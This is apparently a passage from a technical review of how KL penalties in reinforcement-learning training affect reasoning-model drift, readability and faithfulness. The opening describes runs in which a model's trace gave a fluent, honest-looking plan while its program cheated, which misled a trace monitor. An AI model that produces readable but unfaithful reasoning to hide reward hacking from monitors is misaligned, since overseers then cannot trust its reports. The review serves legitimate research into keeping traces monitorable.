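If the penalty does preserve readability, developers may face a trade-off, because AISI's runs suggest that it can also make a trace less informative. A monitor would see clear English about an honest solution, followed by a program that cheats. A fluent account of work the model didn't rely on can be more misleading than garbled text, which at least alerts a reader that something has gone wrong.

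In this trade-off, the loss of faithfulness is better supported than the gain in readability. AISI measured the loss directly, though on one kind of task. The gain is inferred from a common assumption and from Olmo-7B's unquantified gibberish curves.

Any trade-off should also be smaller in most of the mathematics recipes in earlier sections. Their checkers are harder to cheat, and the model usually needs its trace to solve a hard problem, so the outcome reward itself favours traces that contain real working. Most of the recipes that kept a penalty also used a much weaker one than AISI did.

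The direction of the effect also depends on the reference model. AISI's reference model wrote earnest attempts at the problem, so the penalty pulled traces towards earnest attempts. If developers first trained the reference model to disclose its shortcuts, the same penalty would help preserve that behaviour. They could also leave the trace out of the penalty and control its language with a separate reward, as Mistral did. A reward for consistent English doesn't favour an honest-looking plan over a plan to cheat.

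## How far models drift when nothing holds them to the reference

Researchers have measured how far training moves a model from its starting point much more often than how readable its traces are. If a policy trained without the KL penalty (β = 0) stays close to a starting model that writes ordinary text, its traces should stay about as natural as before. At least one model trained this way did stay close on most tokens. But a trace can become hard to follow even when drift is small by the usual measures, and the standard penalty does little to prevent strange words even when it is on.

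### Perplexity under the base model

If a trained model's text has low perplexity under the base model, the base model could easily have written it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that, on AIME 2024, the perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. The trained model's responses were therefore more typical of the base model than much of the base model's own output.

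*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked perplexity during training, with 16 sampled traces per problem, and found the same trend. The policy increasingly wrote responses with low perplexity under the base model, and became less likely to produce the solutions the base model had written, right or wrong. Both analyses compare a model before and after training, so they can't show what a penalty contributed.

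A policy can produce very typical text and still have a large KL divergence from the reference. The average divergence per token is the text's log-perplexity under the reference, minus the policy's entropy. Suppose the reference gives its most likely token a probability of 0.6 at every position, and the policy always picks that token. The text has a low perplexity of 1.67, but the policy's entropy is zero, so the divergence is 0.51 nats per token, or about 2,550 nats over a 5,000-token trace. The trace would look ordinary, apart from a risk of loops. DAPO observes that reasoning models diverge a long way from their starting point, but their text could still be natural.

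### Which tokens change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement on a model trained without the penalty. It compares the next-token probabilities of the base Qwen2.5-32B with those of two trained versions, at each position in responses the trained versions wrote. One version came from DAPO, which has no KL term, and the other from SimpleRL, an open recipe that uses GRPO with tighter constraints. The paper measures the difference with Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. The middle two rows cover only positions where the models clearly disagreed, with a JS divergence above 0.1.

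| On AIME 2024 | DAPO | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with near-zero divergence | over 83% | over 98% |
| Trained model's top choice was in the base model's top three | over 80% | over 90% |
| Trained model's top choice had a base probability below 0.01 | about 5% | almost none |
| Accuracy | 44.8% | 25.5% |

Meng and colleagues attribute DAPO's wider spread to its higher clipping limit and its lack of a KL penalty. The two runs also differed in their training data, and DAPO's model improved far more, so the difference in spread doesn't measure the effect of the penalty.

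The DAPO figures imply that fewer than one token in a hundred was a top choice that the base model would rarely have made. In a 5,000-token trace, that is at most about 40 tokens. Their effect on readability depends on which tokens they are, since 40 stray foreign words would bother a reader but 40 uses of "However" would not. The researchers' word cloud of tokens from the divergent positions shows common function words, reasoning terms and pieces of equations. This is mildly reassuring, but a word cloud sizes words by frequency, so it would hide a variety of odd tokens that each appeared only rarely.

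The sampling settings would also hide some strange tokens. On AIME, Meng and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 70 per cent of the probability, and computed the divergence on the same truncated probabilities. If an ordinary word had a probability of 0.75 and a stray one 0.25, the stray word could never appear. Training usually samples more freely. The researchers report that the share of unchanged positions stayed stable under other settings, but that share measures how many positions changed, not how strange the new tokens were.

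They also tested how much the changed tokens mattered by having the DAPO model write responses but drawing the next token from the base model wherever the two models diverged. Replacing about 10 per cent of the tokens, or 173 per response, cut accuracy from 44.8 per cent to below 8.5 per cent. Most of the replacements were plausible, and many would have looked interchangeable to a human reader. Evidently, changes that greatly affect accuracy can leave the wording ordinary.

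### What limits drift without a penalty

A policy trained at β = 0 learns from its own samples, and this alone tends to favour typical text. In an idealised model with a separate adjustable score for every possible response, the expected policy gradient raises the score of a correct response in proportion to that response's current probability. If the starting model writes a clean solution 10 per cent of the time and a garbled but correct one 0.01 per cent of the time, the clean solution's score rises 1,000 times as fast, even though both earn the same reward. Real networks share weights among responses, which makes the advantage of common wording less dependable, but the mechanism fits the falling perplexities.

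Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate text from elsewhere, lacks this restraint. Meng and colleagues applied it to the same base model and found many more divergent positions than after DAPO. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But a model can keep its abilities and still change how it writes, so this result is only loosely related to readability.

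In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study a theoretical model with one old and one new mode of output. The model can stop producing the old mode, as when a policy switches from Korean to English, or keep producing it in a distorted form, as when its Korean becomes garbled. For reinforcement learning, they prove that the old mode survives and distorts very little when the modes are far apart. But the target of their objective explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the proof doesn't cover training without a KL penalty (β = 0). For TTT-Discover, a recent method that favours the highest reward, they find that a weak KL anchor can let the old mode disappear, although its shape still changes little.

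Fresh samples appear to matter in practice too. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, using samples that lagged well behind the current policy. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with GRPO's penalty at β = 0.005. Large training systems often let samples lag to save time, which weakens one of the limits on drift that a recipe without a penalty relies on.

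Clipping also limits drift, but only within each round of sampling. Meng and colleagues compared two DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with upper limits of 1.2 and 1.28. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged, but the positions that changed most moved further. In *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the wider limit caused a Llama model's mathematics training to crash, so the researchers went back to 1.2. They don't describe the text that the crashed run produced.

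Small learning rates and short runs also keep a policy close to where it started. Shah and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth for 250 steps in their main comparison. With an optimizer such as Adam, which moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, no weight could move by much more than 0.00025 in total. A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would allow about 40 times as much movement at the same rate.

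Meng and colleagues also tracked a DAPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model through 200 steps. Divergence from the base model kept rising until training ended, and it rose fastest at the positions that had already changed most. Low divergence after a short run is therefore weak evidence that it would stay low in a run many times longer.

### How hard the standard penalty pulls

The effect of removing the KL penalty depends on how the penalty was applied. GRPO's estimate of the divergence is correct on average, but its gradient is not. A policy update alters the expected divergence both by changing the estimate for each token and by changing which tokens the policy writes. The gradient includes only the first effect when the estimate is in the loss, and only the second when it is in the reward.

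The consequences depend on the estimator. The simplest is the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref). Its gradient averages to zero over tokens sampled from the current model, because raising the probability of some tokens must lower that of others. The log-ratio therefore gives no penalty on average when it is placed in the loss, whatever the value of β. It does give the correct gradient in the reward, which is where Reinforce++ and RLOO put it, as *SeRL* (2025) notes. Shah and colleagues tried it in the loss with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Some runs became unstable because the term still adds noise, and the stable Qwen runs performed much like a run with no penalty. Comparing such a run with one at β = 0 would not show the effect of removing the penalty, since neither run is penalised on average.

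GRPO's KL estimator does pull the model toward the reference, but unevenly, because its push against a token that is unlikely under the reference never exceeds β. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a missing weight in the KL term. The correction multiplies each token's estimate by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and differentiates through that ratio as well. The push on a sampled token then scales with the log-ratio of its current probability to its reference probability, so it keeps growing as the token becomes less likely under the reference.

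The table shows the average pull on a token's logit, as a multiple of β, at a position with two possible tokens. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability.

| Token | Policy | Reference | GRPO's form | Corrected form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word, spreading | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 down | 0.023 down |
| Nearly impossible word, spreading | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.010 down | 0.068 down |
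| Unusual word, established | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.50 down | 1.7 down |
| Ordinary word, almost gone | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.50 up | 0.007 up |

GRPO's form of the KL penalty pulls almost as hard on an unusual word as on a nearly impossible one. On the nearly impossible word, the corrected form pulls about seven times as hard as GRPO's. In the crude model from the first section, this would cut the number of pushes needed to match random variation from a million to about 20,000 at β = 0.001. But GRPO's form is some 70 times stronger at bringing back an ordinary word that has almost vanished.

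Changing the estimator can also correct the gradient. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), half the squared log-ratio gives a biased estimate of the KL divergence but an unbiased gradient on fresh samples, while GRPO's estimator does the reverse. When used in the loss, the squared log-ratio still treats each token separately, as GRPO's estimator does.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy up to six percentage points higher than DAPO's on two years of AIME problems. Their method also changes the clipping and updates the reference model during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the corrected penalty alone.

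Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with either GRPO's penalty in the loss or the log-ratio in the reward. At a coefficient of β = 0.05, the model trained with the log-ratio in the reward scored a relative 6 per cent higher on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on college science questions. Increasing β lowered performance in both setups, and in a separate test on predicting what code does, the run with no penalty did best. Such results give developers a reason to choose small coefficients.

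GRPO's penalty can still restrain the policy even though its gradient is biased. In the same experiments, KL(reference ‖ policy), the divergence that GRPO's penalty in effect reduces, stayed lower with that penalty than with the log-ratio in the reward. The researchers plotted this divergence and entropy, but not KL(policy ‖ reference), which responds more strongly to words that the reference would almost never generate. They scored the models' accuracy but not their reasoning traces.

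An experiment that switches a penalty on and off may therefore find no difference in readability because the penalty was too weak or pulled in the wrong direction. NVIDIA's entropy study and the visual-spatial runs both used β = 0.0001, and even the penalty of 0.01 in the translation runs may have done little to limit rare words if it used GRPO's form. Measuring both directions of the divergence in both runs would help detect this problem. If the penalised run is no closer to the reference than the unpenalised one, similar readability scores would not be evidence about the effect of a working penalty.

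### Reverse KL, forward KL and no penalty

Li and colleagues compared training without a penalty to training with penalties based on different divergences. They call KL(policy ‖ reference) the reverse KL and KL(reference ‖ policy) the forward KL. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries and tested it on BIRD, the benchmark it was trained for, on Spider, another SQL benchmark, and on mathematics. The figures for several attempts are the percentage of problems the model solved at least once. The mathematics column is an average over six tests with 8 to 64 attempts each.

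| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS divergence | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The reverse KL helped on the training task but left the model worse at mathematics than no penalty did. The forward KL and JS divergence preserved nearly all of its mathematical ability. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and variety, and they come closest to describing the text when they observe that the reverse KL produced a single style of solution and the forward KL several. The number of styles doesn't determine readability, since one clear style would be easier to read than several muddled ones.

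The comparison changes more than the type of divergence. The forward KL and JS penalties applied only to questions that the model had already answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts, about a quarter of the data, and the model trained on the rest with no penalty. Applying the JS penalty to all the questions raised the BIRD score for 16 attempts to 76.6, above the untrained model's, but lowered the score for one attempt to 57.4.

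The forward KL also worked differently from GRPO's penalty, even though GRPO's gradient points towards a token-level forward KL. Li and colleagues saved correct responses from the starting model and trained the policy to keep them likely, so it kept practising whole solutions in its original style. GRPO's penalty compares the two models only on text the current policy has written. Once that text is garbled, the penalty pulls the policy towards whatever the reference would write after a garbled opening. Training on saved clean traces looks more promising for readability, but nobody has tested it for that purpose.

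### From closeness to readability

Average perplexity can hide a small number of very strange tokens. Suppose a trace has a perplexity of 1.5 under the reference, and training then inserts one nonsense token in every 200, each with a reference probability of one in a million. The perplexity rises only to about 1.6, even though a 5,000-token trace would contain 25 nonsense tokens. If training also makes the policy choose likelier words elsewhere, as the perplexity studies suggest, the total could fall while nonsense tokens become more common. Counting the tokens below some very low reference probability, and reading them in context, would reveal much more than the average.

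A count of changed positions can also miss a large change in readability, because Meng and colleagues compared the two models after the same preceding text, which the trained model had written. If the trained model answered every Korean question in English, it would disagree sharply with the reference at the first word. After a few English words, the reference would also continue in English, so the two models would agree almost everywhere else. The count would be low, even though the person who asked the question might not be able to read any of the trace.

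Terse notes raise the same problem. Once a trace has omitted verbs for a paragraph, the base model will tend to continue that way, so later clipped sentences will show little or no shift. Meng and colleagues found that divergence was highest on average near the start of responses, where a choice of language or style would show up. They attribute this to early decisions about how to approach the problem, which is plausible for English mathematics questions, but their measure can't distinguish a new approach from a new style.

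Staying close to the starting model also does little to keep traces readable if that model's own traces are hard to read. In the study of cross-lingual collapse, even before any reinforcement learning, up to a quarter of the words in some models' traces were in a different script from the question.
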